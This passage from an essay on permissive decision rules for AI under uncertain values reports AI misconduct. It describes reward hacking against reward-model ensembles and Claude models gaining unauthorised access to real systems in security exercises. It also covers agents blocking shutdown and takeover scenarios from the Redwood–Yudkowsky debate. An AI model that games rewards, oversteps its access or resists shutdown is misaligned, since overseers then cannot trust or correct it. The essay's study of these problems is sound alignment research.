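The results were similar with the larger evaluator. With 64 candidates, the summary that a single large reward model scored highest beat an unselected summary 85.3% of the time. Choosing by the mean score of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when they had the same pretraining and 90.0% when their pretraining differed. Choosing by the lowest of the five scores, with different pretraining, gave 88.3%.

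These averages can hide rare failures. In one dialogue example from Eisenstein and colleagues, one reward model gives a positive score to an off-topic reply that other members of the ensemble correctly mark down. The constant ratio also may not hold for sets much larger than 64 candidates. Coste and colleagues used 12,500 and found overoptimization with some single reward models.

Reward models trained on comparisons learn only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so each model's scores for that prompt may all be shifted by an arbitrary constant. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that these shifts can make the lowest or median score in an ensemble meaningless, and they changed the training to fix this. The shifts also cause problems for interval dominance, which needs a common scale, but they do not affect maximality or E-admissibility.

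### Answers that every member overrates

Combining reward models helps reduce errors that differ between them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. If a proxy reward is close enough to the true reward on the original model's answers, the gains from optimizing the proxy carry over to the true reward. Averaging several reward models can bring the proxy closer.

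*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) used reward models to select among answers from a model with 70 billion parameters and measured how often the chosen answer was correct. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best single reward model reached 58.4%. Combining the five most accurate reward models raised this to 64.1%, but combining five scores from the best one, obtained with five different prompts, lowered it to 55.3%.

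Different reward models can still make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues found several examples using reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to raise the reward and can change its output much more than best-of-n does. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were in list form, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were. In the Reddit task, summaries became about twice as long. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to these changes, so combining the scores did not prevent them. This counts against the more optimistic conclusion of Coste and colleagues, who nearly eliminated overoptimization by combining conservative scores with a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

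A similar failure appears in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which trained a model on the combined judgement of several evaluators. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell, while the evaluators' combined score kept rising. The model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even though the answers were wrong.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why more members may add little. If $J$ judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

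$$\frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. At a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth slightly less than two.

Afrin and Shihab also bound how much quality a search can lose by picking the answer with the highest average score. If the errors have light tails, the bound grows as $\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of candidates, so going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises it by only 41%. The guarantee doesn't cover heavy-tailed errors.

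Another of their results applies to any rule that relies on the judges' scores. Suppose that every judge overrates an answer by 3 points. The scores would be the same if the answer were 3 points better and the judges were right, so no calculation from the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. Maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance would each permit the same answers in both cases. Low disagreement doesn't rule out a shared error, because an error that all judges share produces no disagreement. Detecting it takes outside evidence, such as a check of the facts.

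*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that when judges decide by majority vote and most wrong answers fool most judges, adding votes makes wrong answers more likely to pass. For example, if each judge independently has a 60% chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority vote among five judges accepts it 68% of the time, and a majority vote among 25 accepts it 85% of the time.

An answer that every reward model overrates is more dangerous for a permissive rule than one that only a single model favours. If all the models rank the overrated answer above the good ones, maximality and E-admissibility reject the good ones, just as they do when every function omits the same value.

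### What a direct test would require

No published experiment appears to apply maximality, E-admissibility or interval dominance to a set of reward models as the number of options grows. The closest studies combine the models' scores or use one model at a time, and most report the quality of a single selected answer. They don't show how bad the worst permitted answer would be or how many good answers the rules would keep.

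Researchers could test this with existing technology by recording every member's score for every answer, computing the three permitted sets as $n$ increases, and checking the true quality of every answer in them. For E-admissibility with weighted averages, Denœux describes a linear program that can test each undominated option. Because the reward models are positively correlated, the permitted sets should be smaller than those counted earlier for independent functions. The most useful figures would be the worst quality in each set and the share of answers worse than an unselected one.

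One existing procedure does keep a set of answers. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, the system can collect every answer that a judge accepts and submit one of them at random. If the judge accepts a fraction $s$ of all answers, and a fraction $a$ are both accepted and correct, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^n\right).$$

This rises with $n$ and levels off at $a/s$, so a larger option set does no harm. But the formula does not apply to the permissive rules, because they compare options with each other, whereas the judge considers each answer separately and never removes one because a better one is available.

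Evidence about agents that act in the world is less controlled. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, which gave them options the designers had not intended. Anthropic found that the models tended to discount evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no sign of goals beyond those tasks. In a simulated replication, the model from the most serious incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These cases show capable systems taking harmful, unintended actions once these became available. They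 do not test a permissive rule, because nobody had given the models an explicit set of utility functions or recorded which plans such a set would have permitted.

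## When a larger option set rules extremes out

An agent that can find an extreme plan can often find variations on it. If one variation brings slightly more gain and does less damage, it dominates the original, which maximality and E-admissibility both then reject. This *repair argument* is the strongest case that larger option sets rule extremes out. Nobody appears to have published it for permissive rules, but writers on AI risk have debated a similar argument about systems with a single goal.

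### Damage that adds nothing

Most plans have many parts, and the harmful part may contribute little to the gain. Chlorofluorocarbons were good refrigerants, but they destroyed ozone in the upper atmosphere. Destroying ozone did not help them cool food, so chemists could look for other compounds that cooled about as well without destroying it. In the running example, e = (30, −50) is the harmful plan and f = (31, 2) is a successful repair, because f is better than e on both functions.

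The matching condition requires the repair to beat e on $u_1$, not just equal it. The repair might do so if avoiding the damage saves resources that the agent can use to increase $u_1$. The same condition applies to other kinds of new options, such as asking a person before acting.

A toy calculation suggests how much a wider search could help. Suppose each variation on a harmful plan has a 1% chance of scoring higher on $u_1$ and an independent 50% chance of scoring higher on $u_2$. Each variation then has a 0.5% chance of dominating the plan, but the chance that at least one of a thousand independent variations does is 99.3%. If there are ten other functions instead of one, each with an independent 50% chance, the chance that at least one of the thousand dominates the plan falls to about 1%.

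Repair also fails when the gain comes from the damage itself. In the railway example, one function gives the highest value to the crash, so removing the crash from the plan also removes everything this function rewards.

A successful repair can still do damage that no admissible function accounts for. Hydrofluorocarbons, for example, which replaced many chlorofluorocarbons, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases.

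### A repair that falls one unit short

Suppose the agent finds g = (29, 2) instead of f. Option g is 52 units better than e on $u_2$ but one unit worse on $u_1$. All three rules still permit e, because that one-unit lead keeps it first on $u_1$.

But e now ranks first under far fewer weightings. If an alternative gives up $s$ units on $u_1$ and gains $m$ units on $u_2$, it is better than e whenever the weight on $u_1$ is below

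$$\frac{m}{m+s}.$$

For g, this is 52/53, or about 98.1%. The table gives the same figure for other alternatives.

| Best alternative to e | e ranks first when the weight on $u_1$ is above |
|---|---|
| a = (10, 0) | 71.4% |
| (20, 2) | 83.9% |
| (25, 2) | 91.2% |
| g = (29, 2) | 98.1% |
| (29.9, 2) | 99.8% |
| f = (31, 2) | never |

If the designers can establish that $u_1$ deserves at most 98% of the weight, g dominates e, so both maximality and E-admissibility reject e. At 98%, g is worth 28.46 and e is worth 28.40, and g's lead grows as the weight falls. Without g, the designers would need evidence for a limit of about 71% to rule out e.

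As the agent finds better repairs, the designers can therefore rule out the extreme option while knowing less about the right weights. With g available, they only need to know that one unit of $u_1$ is worth at most 49 units of $u_2$. Interval dominance still permits e, because e's best value of 28.4 is far above the worst value of any alternative.

Adding options can also undo this benefit. An option worth (32, −60) would rank first whenever $u_1$ has more than about 95% of the weight, so the 98% limit would allow it. The agent would then need a repair for this option too, and in general a larger option set rules out extremes only if the agent has a repair for each new extreme.

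### Cheap repairs that an agent may refuse

The published debate is about how much a powerful AI system would have to give up to spare humanity. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers systems that seize power against their developers' intentions. Their industrial expansion would kill everyone by default, perhaps by boiling the oceans. To keep people alive, the systems would probably have to delay the expansion by less than a month and give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. A very slight motivation to keep people alive might therefore be enough.

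Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the opposing position in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*. A system that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only about 0.000000045% of the sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for 77 dollars from his 170 billion dollar fortune. Arnault can easily afford it but has no reason to pay. Likewise, Yudkowsky argues, a system that does not care about people will not give up even a tiny share of the sunlight for them.

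Both sides agree that keeping people alive would take a tiny share of the system's resources, but they disagree about whether it would care about people at all. Redwood Research thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that it would have at least a small motivation to keep them alive, and about a 70% chance that it would have a sufficient one. Yudkowsky thinks creating this motivation is the hard part. If developers could do that, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because human bodies use about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, which is a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

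In the example with e and g, a repair that sacrifices very little has a tiny $s$. The threshold $m/(m+s)$ is then just below 100%, so the agent prefers the repair if it puts any appreciable weight on $u_2$. A function with no weight on $u_2$ still ranks e higher. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore more serious for permissive rules than for an agent with one function, because a single admissible function that gives no weight to people is enough to keep the extreme permitted. Designers can meet the objection only by ensuring that every admissible function gives people some weight.

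Redwood Research also describes cases where a slight motivation would not be enough. Killing many people might make a takeover more likely to succeed. A very impatient system might consider even a month's delay a large loss, and systems in an industrial race might lose to the others if they accepted any delay. Finally, a system might never get around to such a small priority, as often happens in human organisations.

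A small share of the resources can also be a large amount. Suppose that $u_1$ rises in proportion to resources, and that a repair uses a fixed share of them and always adds 52 units to $u_2$. If resources grow a thousandfold, so does the amount of $u_1$ lost to the repair. A rise in that loss from 1 unit to 1,000 lowers the threshold from 98.1% to 4.9%, so greater capability makes the agent less willing to repair the plan. But if $u_1$ rises with the logarithm of resources, using a fixed share lowers $u_1$ by the same amount at any scale.

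### Repairs that a search misses

Sometimes a free repair exists but the search doesn't find it. Ikeda, Kita and Kobayashi (2001), in *Failure of Pareto-based MOEAs*, give an example from multi-objective optimisation. An option is a pair of numbers $(x, y)$, each between −50 and 50, and the aim is to make three scores as low as possible:

$$x^2, \quad (x-20)^2, \quad y^2.$$

The first two scores conflict, so any $x$ from 0 to 20 can be part of a good compromise. The third score conflicts with nothing, so $y$ should always be 0.

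The option (8, 40) scores 64, 144 and 1,600. The option (12, 6) is far closer to the frontier, with scores of 144, 64 and 36, but it does not dominate (8, 40) because it is worse on the first score. Even if ties are allowed, an option dominates (8, 40) only if its $x$ is exactly 8 and its $y$ is closer to zero. A search that changes both numbers at random almost never keeps $x$ at exactly 8. Ikeda and colleagues ran such a search, keeping up to 100 undominated options, and it ended with options scattered over the whole range of $y$.

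A search that changes one number at a time can easily find the repair, because it can lower $y$ and leave $x$ alone. But it also fails if the problem is rotated so that changing any one number affects both $x$ and $y$. So an agent's chance of repairing a plan depends on whether it can isolate the harmful part, as well as on how many plans it examines. This is some reason to expect more capable agents to do better than random search.

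Ikeda and colleagues call options like (8, 40) *dominance-resistant*. Zheng, Deng and Wang (2025), in *Weak Pareto Boundary*, measure this resistance by how rarely a random sample contains an option that dominates the one in question. Suppose an option is almost unbeatable on $\nu$ of the functions and poor on the rest, and lies a small distance $\Delta$ from the boundary where no further improvement on those $\nu$ functions is possible without a loss elsewhere. If samples are spread evenly over the feasible outcomes, the chance of finding one that dominates it is roughly proportional to

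$$\Delta^{\nu}.$$

An option ten times closer to the boundary is therefore ten times harder to remove if $\nu = 1$, and a thousand times harder if $\nu = 3$. An option on the boundary has zero chance of being removed.

The problem can also reinforce itself, because many search methods create new options by varying the ones they have kept. Zheng and colleagues note that once dominance-resistant options fill the kept set, most new options appear near them, and the search may miss the frontier.

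### Rejecting options that gain little and lose much

Another response is to change the rule so that g rules out e even though g falls one unit short. Under *near-dominance*, an alternative rules out an option if it is much better on at least one function and worse by at most a small tolerance on any other. With a tolerance of 1 unit and "much better" set at 10 units, g rules out e.

Optimisation researchers use a related condition called ε-dominance. As Laumanns (2018), in *Stochastic convergence of random search to fixed size Pareto set approximations*, defines it, $y$ ε-dominates $x$ if

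$$u_i(y) + \varepsilon_i \geq u_i(x) \quad \text{for every function } u_i.$$

This includes the tolerance but does not require $x$ to be much worse on anything. Laumanns uses it to find a small set of options that approximates the whole frontier. It is less suitable for rejecting options, because two options that differ by less than the tolerance ε-dominate each other, so a rule that rejects ε-dominated options would reject both and might leave none. *The Cone epsilon-Dominance* (2020) similarly criticizes ε-dominance for tending to discard viable options.

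Ikeda and colleagues propose a different condition, α-domination, which limits how much of one function a gain on another can be worth. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the amounts by which $y$ is better than $x$ on the two functions, with negative numbers for losses. Then $y$ α-dominates $x$ if

$$\delta_1 + \alpha_{12}\,\delta_2 \geq 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \delta_2 + \alpha_{21}\,\delta_1 \geq 0,$$

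with at least one inequality strict. For g against e, $\delta_1 = -1$ and $\delta_2 = 52$. If both rates are 1/49, the sums are about 0.06 and 51.98, so g α-dominates e. Apart from ties, this is the same as ordinary dominance with the weight on $u_1$ limited to between 2% and 98%.

Such limits are useful because people can often set them without knowing the exact exchange rate. Ikeda and colleagues compare this to currencies. Few people know today's exact rate between the dollar and the euro, but almost anyone can say that a dollar is worth at least 0.1 euro and a euro at least 0.1 dollar.

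Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp (2026), in *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making*, use a cap $L$ instead. They exclude an option if some alternative gains more than $L$ units on one function for each unit it loses on any other. With $L = 50$, this rule excludes e because g gains 52 units for the one it loses relative to e. They think options with such extreme trade-offs are of little practical interest. Their method finds the cutoffs by solving at most two optimisation problems per function.

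### What near-dominance can get wrong

A tighter limit removes more of the frontier. In the example from Ikeda and colleagues, the frontier runs from $x = 0$ to $x = 20$. With a rate of 1/100, frontier options from about $x = 0.2$ to $x = 19.8$ remain, but so do many options with the wrong $y$. A rate of 1/3 removes most of the options with the wrong $y$, but leaves only the part of the frontier from $x = 5$ to $x = 15$.

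Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The dilemma between eliminating dominance-resistant solutions and preserving boundary solutions*, tested this on a frontier with very steep ends. Two scores have to be as low as possible, and the frontier is

$$f_1^{1/4} + f_2^{1/4} = 1.$$

At one end of this frontier, the scores are 0 and 1. Allowing the first to rise to 0.06 brings the second down to about 0.065, so a tolerance of 0.06 is enough to reject the end point. Four of the five methods Wang and colleagues tested for removing dominance-resistant options found only options near the middle of the frontier. Like e, the end points combine a small gain with a large loss, but Wang and colleagues point out that they may be the best choices for someone who cares mainly about one score. The agent cannot tell from the scores whether it is removing a harmful extreme or a good one.

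A fixed tolerance at least limits the loss from a mistake. If g rules out e and $u_1$ turns out to be exactly right, the agent loses only one unit by choosing g. A limit on trade-off rates does not cap the loss in this way. At a rate of 1/49, an option worth (−50, 5,000) would rule out e, g and all four original options, because its score on $u_2$ outweighs its loss on $u_1$. If that score were wrong, the rule would have excluded every good option in favour of a new harmful extreme.

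A different weakness of fixed tolerances is that the result can depend on the order in which options arrive. Suppose the options are worth (30, 0), (29, 10) and (28, 20), with a tolerance of 1 and "much worse" again set at 10. If all three are available at once, the second rules out the first and the third rules out the second, so only the third remains. But if the agent starts with the last two, it discards (29, 10). When (30, 0) arrives, it is two units better than (28, 20) on $u_1$, so the agent keeps both. Trade-off rates avoid this because α-domination is transitive. To avoid it with a fixed tolerance, an agent would have to remember options it has rejected.

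Both versions depend on the scale of the functions. If the agent knows only the order of the options, the gap between 30 and 29 has no definite size. A percentage tolerance does not fix this, because the zero point of a utility function is usually arbitrary too. Adding 1,000 to every value of $u_1$ changes no preference, but it reduces the gap from 3.3% of e's value to 0.1%.

Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp ran into the scaling problem when they tested three objectives with ranges in the ratio 1 to 3 to 9. Their method removed useful parts of the frontier until they divided each objective by its range. But the range depends on which options are available. Suppose the agent has b, c, e and g. The range is 30 on $u_1$ and 60 on $u_2$. After rescaling, g gains 26 times as much as it loses compared with e, so a cap of 10 excludes e. Now suppose the agent also gets an option worth (31, −5,000).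 The range of $u_2$ grows to 5,010, and g's gain shrinks to about a third of its loss. The cap still excludes the new option, but it permits e again. Adding an option has made a rejected extreme permissible, which violates property alpha. Designers can prevent this by fixing the units before the search begins.

### Lotteries remove the compromise

A larger option set can also rule out moderate options and leave the extremes. In the original example, adding lotteries between a and b has this effect. A lottery that gives a with probability 52% and b with probability 48% is worth (5.2, 4.8), so maximality now rules out the compromise c = (5, 4) but still permits a and b.

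On average the lottery is a better compromise than c, but it never produces a moderate outcome, because the agent ends up with either a or b.

The effect is stronger when the extremes are more harmful. Maximality previously permitted the options (30, −10) and (−10, 30) alongside a, b and c. A lottery that gives the first option with probability 51% and the second otherwise is worth (10.4, 9.6), so it dominates both a and c. The reverse lottery dominates b. Maximality now permits only the two extremes and lotteries that include them, and every possible outcome is worth −10 on one of the two functions.

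These results assume that each function assigns a lottery its average payoff. A designer who wants to limit the worst outcome could apply the rule to each possible outcome separately or exclude lotteries from the option set.

### Dividing resources

Dividing resources has the opposite effect if returns diminish. Suppose the agent can split 100 units of a resource between two uses, and each function equals the square root of the amount given to its use. Giving everything to one use produces a = (10, 0) or b = (0, 10), as before. An equal division produces about (7.1, 7.1). This division also dominates c, but each function's value is certain.

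Small transfers improve on an extreme option for the widest range of weights. If the agent starts from a and moves one unit of the resource to the second use, the result is about (9.95, 1). The first function loses 0.05 and the second gains 1, so the new division is better than a whenever the first function has less than about 95% of the weight. Smaller transfers bring this threshold arbitrarily close to 100%, so some division dominates a if the first function's weight has any limit below 100%. With constant returns, where each unit of the resource is worth the same in either use, the limit would have to be below 50%.

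Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, applies diminishing returns to conflicts between people and countries. Suppose two parties begin with equal resources and the total grows a thousandfold. If utility is the natural logarithm of resources, a party that receives half of the new total gains 6.9, and one that takes 90% gains 7.5. The party left with 10% still gains 5.3. Trying to take 90% therefore adds little to an already large gain, and it may start a conflict that destroys everything. The difference between half and 90% is 0.59 however much the total grows, so the argument relies on the parties comparing that difference with the gains available to both.

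If each party's utility is an admissible function, this kind of growth creates many options that dominate the present situation. But taking everything is still each party's top-ranked option, unless the designers limit the weights or include the risk of conflict.

Goods that several parties value can produce the same benefit even without diminishing returns. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can use their galaxy for something only they value or for something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Suppose the shared use is worth a thousandth as much to each person as the private one. Each person then gets one unit of value if everyone chooses the private use, but a thousand if everyone chooses the shared use.

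Some goods cannot be shared in this way. Drexler accepts that people who care about their relative status will benefit less from growth, although a rich society can have large differences in wealth and still give everyone a high standard of living. He considers the desire for power over others a harder problem, because more resources do not let two parties each dominate the other.

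## How an agent picks among permitted options

A permissive rule often returns several options, but an agent can act on only one. Of the five options a = (10, 0), b = (0, 10), c = (5, 4), d = (4.5, 3) and e = (30, −50), maximality permits a, b, c and e. An agent that follows maximality might therefore choose the moderate c or the harmful extreme e. The danger from e depends on how the agent chooses among the permitted options, and partly on what it takes permission to mean.

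### What permission means

Levi says that when E-admissibility permits an option, the agent has merely "failed to eliminate" it, and that choosing it involves no judgement that it is best. On this reading, the agent may still have reasons of another kind to avoid the option. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, instead treats every option that passes the rule as a rational choice.

Mogensen applies maximality to charity. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about 7,500 dollars on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, saves a young child's life for about 4,500 dollars. But both gifts have effects that continue for centuries. Saving children may enlarge the population, or shrink it if parents respond by having fewer children, and either change could be good or bad. Saving children may also change the chance of human extinction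 very slightly, which can outweigh everything else because so many future lives are at stake. Mogensen thinks the evidence is too thin for precise probabilities, so a rational donor has a set of probability functions, each giving every gift an expected utility. If giving to Make-A-Wish has the higher expected utility under even one of these functions, maximality permits it.

Mogensen argues only that nobody has good enough grounds to dismiss maximality, and does not recommend Make-A-Wish. He also admits that he cannot prove the donor's set of probability functions must be so wide. A third charity could rule out Make-A-Wish by beating it on every function, even without beating the malaria charity. But Mogensen expects the same doubts about long-run effects to arise for other charities that help very poor people. If he is right, adding them would not narrow the choice.

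Mogensen prefers maximality to E-admissibility partly because of how people bet. In one example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Mogensen counts this against E-admissibility because no single probability of drawing black makes both bets strictly better than their alternatives. This argument seems weak if permission is all that matters, because E-admissibility accepts ties, and each bet ties with its alternative when a third of the balls are black.

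The usual complaint about maximality is that it permits too much. Suppose someone thinks a pause in AI development would either reduce the risk of human extinction or increase it by the same amount, and puts the probability of a reduction between 45% and 65%. Supporting the pause is best at 65%, and opposing it is best at 45%. Doing nothing is better than opposing at 65% and better than supporting at 45%, so maximality permits all three. To defend an option, one only has to find, for each rival, an admissible probability at which that rival does worse, even if little evidence supports that probability. Probabilities inside the range don't affect what is permitted, because an option that is better at both ends is better everywhere in between. All three options are also permitted for someone who is certain that the odds are exactly even, since they then tie.

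Defenders can reply that maximality is only a first step, after which the agent can use the rest of its information to choose among the permitted options. For example, if reducing risk counts as 1 and increasing it counts as −1, averaging over the range of probabilities gives support a value of 0.1 and opposition a value of −0.1. But an agent willing to average had little need for a range in the first place.

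A permissive rule is compatible with any good policy, but also with many bad ones. If the set contains the right function, all three rules permit whatever that function ranks first. If $u_2$ is the right function in the five-option example, the rules permit both b, the best choice, and e, the worst.

### The same options, picked in four ways

The table applies four simple ways of picking to the five options.

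| Way of picking | After maximality (a, b, c, e) | After E-admissibility (a, b, e) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random draw | each with probability 1/4 | each with probability 1/3 |
| Highest worst-case value | c | a or b |
| Highest best-case value | e | e |
| Keep c unless something beats it on every function | c | c is no longer available |

Interval dominance permits all five options, so a random draw selects e with probability 1/5. The most permissive rule is the safest of the three here because it leaves more moderate options in the draw.

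Uniform draws are also weak because their odds depend on how many versions of a plan the agent finds. Suppose it finds nine near-copies of e, each slightly better than the last on $u_1$ and slightly worse on $u_2$. None dominates another, so maximality permits them all, and the chance of picking a harmful extreme rises from 25% to 77%.

An agent can avoid most of this problem by drawing a weight at random and choosing the option that ranks first under it. If every weight on $u_1$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the agent picks b in 50% of choices, e in 29% and a in 21%. Benavoli and colleagues use a similar model for people choosing between options they cannot compare, in which a person's weights vary from one choice to the next around an intended value. If the person intends equal weights and the weight on $u_1$ follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 10, e ranks first in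 about 2.3% of choices.

In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler uses the name Γ-maximax for the rule that picks the option with the highest best-case value. This rule always picks an option that some admissible function ranks first, so none of the three permissive rules can filter out its choice. Other criteria for choosing among permitted options can have a similar effect. If an agent picks the permitted plan that earns the most money, it maximises money as a proxy, and each new extreme plan in the permitted set is another candidate.

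### Worst-case choice, and why the order matters

Suppose an agent's only option is (5, 5), which is worth 5 on each of two value functions. The agent then gains the options (11, 0) and (0, 11). However the two functions are weighted, at least one of the new options is worth 5.5 or more, so E-admissibility rejects (5, 5). Both remaining options have a worst-case value of 0, so even with a worst-case tie-break, gaining options has lowered the agent's guaranteed value from 5 to 0. Maximality permits all three options because neither new option beats (5, 5) on both functions. The same tie-break then selects (5, 5), which keeps the guaranteed value at 5.

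If the agent applies maximality first, new options cannot lower the guarantee because, as Levi notes, the two steps together give the same result as worst-case choice from the whole option set. Adding options cannot reduce the highest worst-case value in that set.

Levi nevertheless applies E-admissibility first. In his example of two gambles that pay 55 or lose 45, his procedure requires the agent to take one of them, although doing nothing would avoid any loss. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin apply the worst-case rule to all the options, so their agent would do nothing. Walley treats worst-case choice as one of several optional tie-breaks. Levi also regards it as optional, and says it expresses a secondary concern for security that becomes relevant only once expected utility cannot narrow the options further. He once allowed maximality in special cases but later withdrew this.

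His position is reasonable for a gambler who thinks a good chance of gain matters more than safety. It is much less suitable for an AI designer who wants to limit damage, because the first step can discard the option that limits damage.

Worst-case choice can also forgo large benefits. Mogensen objects that it makes agents act as though the worst estimate for each option were correct. An agent that follows it would pick an option that two functions both value at 4.1 over one that they value at 1,000 and 4. A single pessimistic function can also determine the choice. If one function gives every unfamiliar medical treatment a very low value, the agent will never try one, even if all the other functions rate it highly.

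### Keeping the status quo

In the 1980s, the economist Truman Bewley proposed that an agent with several probability functions should keep what it has unless an alternative is better on all of them. Under this rule, an agent that starts with c stays there, because none of the other four options beats c on both functions. An agent that starts with d moves to c. The agent never makes a move that is worse on any admissible function, and it can still accept good extremes such as (40, 40).

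The result depends heavily on the starting point. An agent that starts with e stays with e, because nothing else in the set is worth more than 30 on $u_1$. The starting point can also be unclear. If a system is already flooding a room to fill a cauldron, the starting point could be letting the water run or turning it off.

The rule can also paralyze the agent. From c, the agent would refuse (1,000, 3.9) because of a loss of 0.1 on $u_2$. The rule also does not protect a value that every function omits, so the content recommender described earlier would still give up community well-being for more revenue and engagement.

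### Sampling from trusted behaviour

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more selective kind of random choice called a *quantilizer*. It starts with a trusted distribution $D$ over actions, such as what people usually do in the same situation, ranks the actions by a utility function, and samples from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 1$, it imitates the trusted behaviour, and as $q$ approaches 0, it approaches maximising utility over the actions in $D$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

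The quantilizer's chance of choosing any action $x$ is at most

$$\frac{D(x)}{q}.$$

For example, suppose people choose d 60% of the time, c 30%, a 5%, b 4.9% and e 0.1%. If $u_1$ ranks the options, the top 10% of this distribution contains all of e and a and some of c. A quantilizer with $q = 10\%$ then picks a 50% of the time, c 49% and e 1%. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar limit, since it can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely as it is in a single sample.

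The agent can use a permissive rule instead of the ranking and sample from $D$ only among permitted options. With maximality, the chance of e is then 0.25%, a hundredth of its chance in a uniform draw. But this protection weakens as the option set grows. If $D$ gives all options the same probability, excluding most of them makes each remaining option more likely. In the earlier model with five independent functions, maximality permits about 157 of 1,000 options and 1,880 of a million, which multiplies a permitted option's chance by about 6 and 530 respectively. If one option in 10,000 is catastrophic and maximality permits all the catastrophic ones, the chance of picking one grows from about 0.06% with 1,000 options to about 5% with a million.

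*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. This doesn't require checking each apple, but it does require knowing that the heap is mostly good, and it is unclear where such a trusted distribution would come from. New options make this especially difficult because nobody has a record of how people choose among previously impossible actions. $D$ may give such actions almost no probability, and the quantilizer would then avoid good extremes along with bad ones. If the agent discovers f = (31, 2), which beats e on both functions, but people have never chosen it, the agent will not choose it either.

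*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses scepticism about weaker optimisation in general. The paper predicts that the method would significantly reduce performance, because it restricts all of an agent's planning, including the harmless parts.

### Random choice by design

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training AI agents to choose at random between some options, so that they do not resist being switched off. The agents would have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a *trajectory* is a possible life of the agent from start to shutdown. An agent trained this way has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, which Thornley defines as choosing between them at random. Improving one of the trajectories does not change this, so discovering a much better long trajectory does not give the agent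 a reason to live longer.

Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions change the probability of each length. For example, suppose an agent that wants paperclips will make 2 if people shut it down early and 10 if they shut it down late, with both equally likely. It can give up one paperclip to block the off switch, which makes late shutdown 99% likely. An ordinary maximiser blocks the switch, because the expected number of paperclips rises from 6 to 8.92. Thornley's agent leaves the switch alone, because blocking it would mean one fewer paperclip whether shutdown comes early (1 instead of 2) or late (9 instead of 10).

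Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents this way, giving less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length to encourage varied choices. In simple grid games, the agents collected coins and could press a button to postpone shutdown. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they chose between lengths almost as evenly as possible and collected close to the most coins possible at each length. Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that, in tests unlike the training, agents trained this way were significantly less likely to pay to influence when shutdown happened.

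Results from grid games and small models are limited evidence about much more capable systems. The design also addresses only one motive for extreme behaviour. The agent still maximises among trajectories of the same length, so it picks e if $u_1$ represents its preferences and all five options last equally long.

### Asking a person

An agent can also leave the final choice to a person. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −12. Acting has an expected value of 1.2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the action's value and decides rationally, waiting is worth 6, because she will stop the action when it is bad. If the robot were certain of the action's value, waiting would add nothing, and a person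 who made mistakes would only make the result worse.

Benavoli and colleagues tested this with 1,000 simulated utility functions, giving the system 30 error-prone comparisons for each. A system that kept only its best estimate never deferred to the person, whereas systems that represented their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues also show that if asking carries a penalty, a system that is certain of the person's utility never asks, even if she is perfectly rational.

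Benavoli and colleagues then extend the game to a person with several utility functions. She accepts a proposal only if it is better than the status quo, and otherwise keeps the status quo. If she is rational, nothing dominates deferring to her, but a permissive rule can also permit acting without her consent. For example, if the status quo is c, worth (5, 4), and the system could do e, worth (30, −50), she would refuse e if asked. Neither c nor e dominates the other, so maximality permits the system to impose e without asking. They say that the system takes no action when its choices are incomparable, but maximality does not require this, so designers have to build it in.

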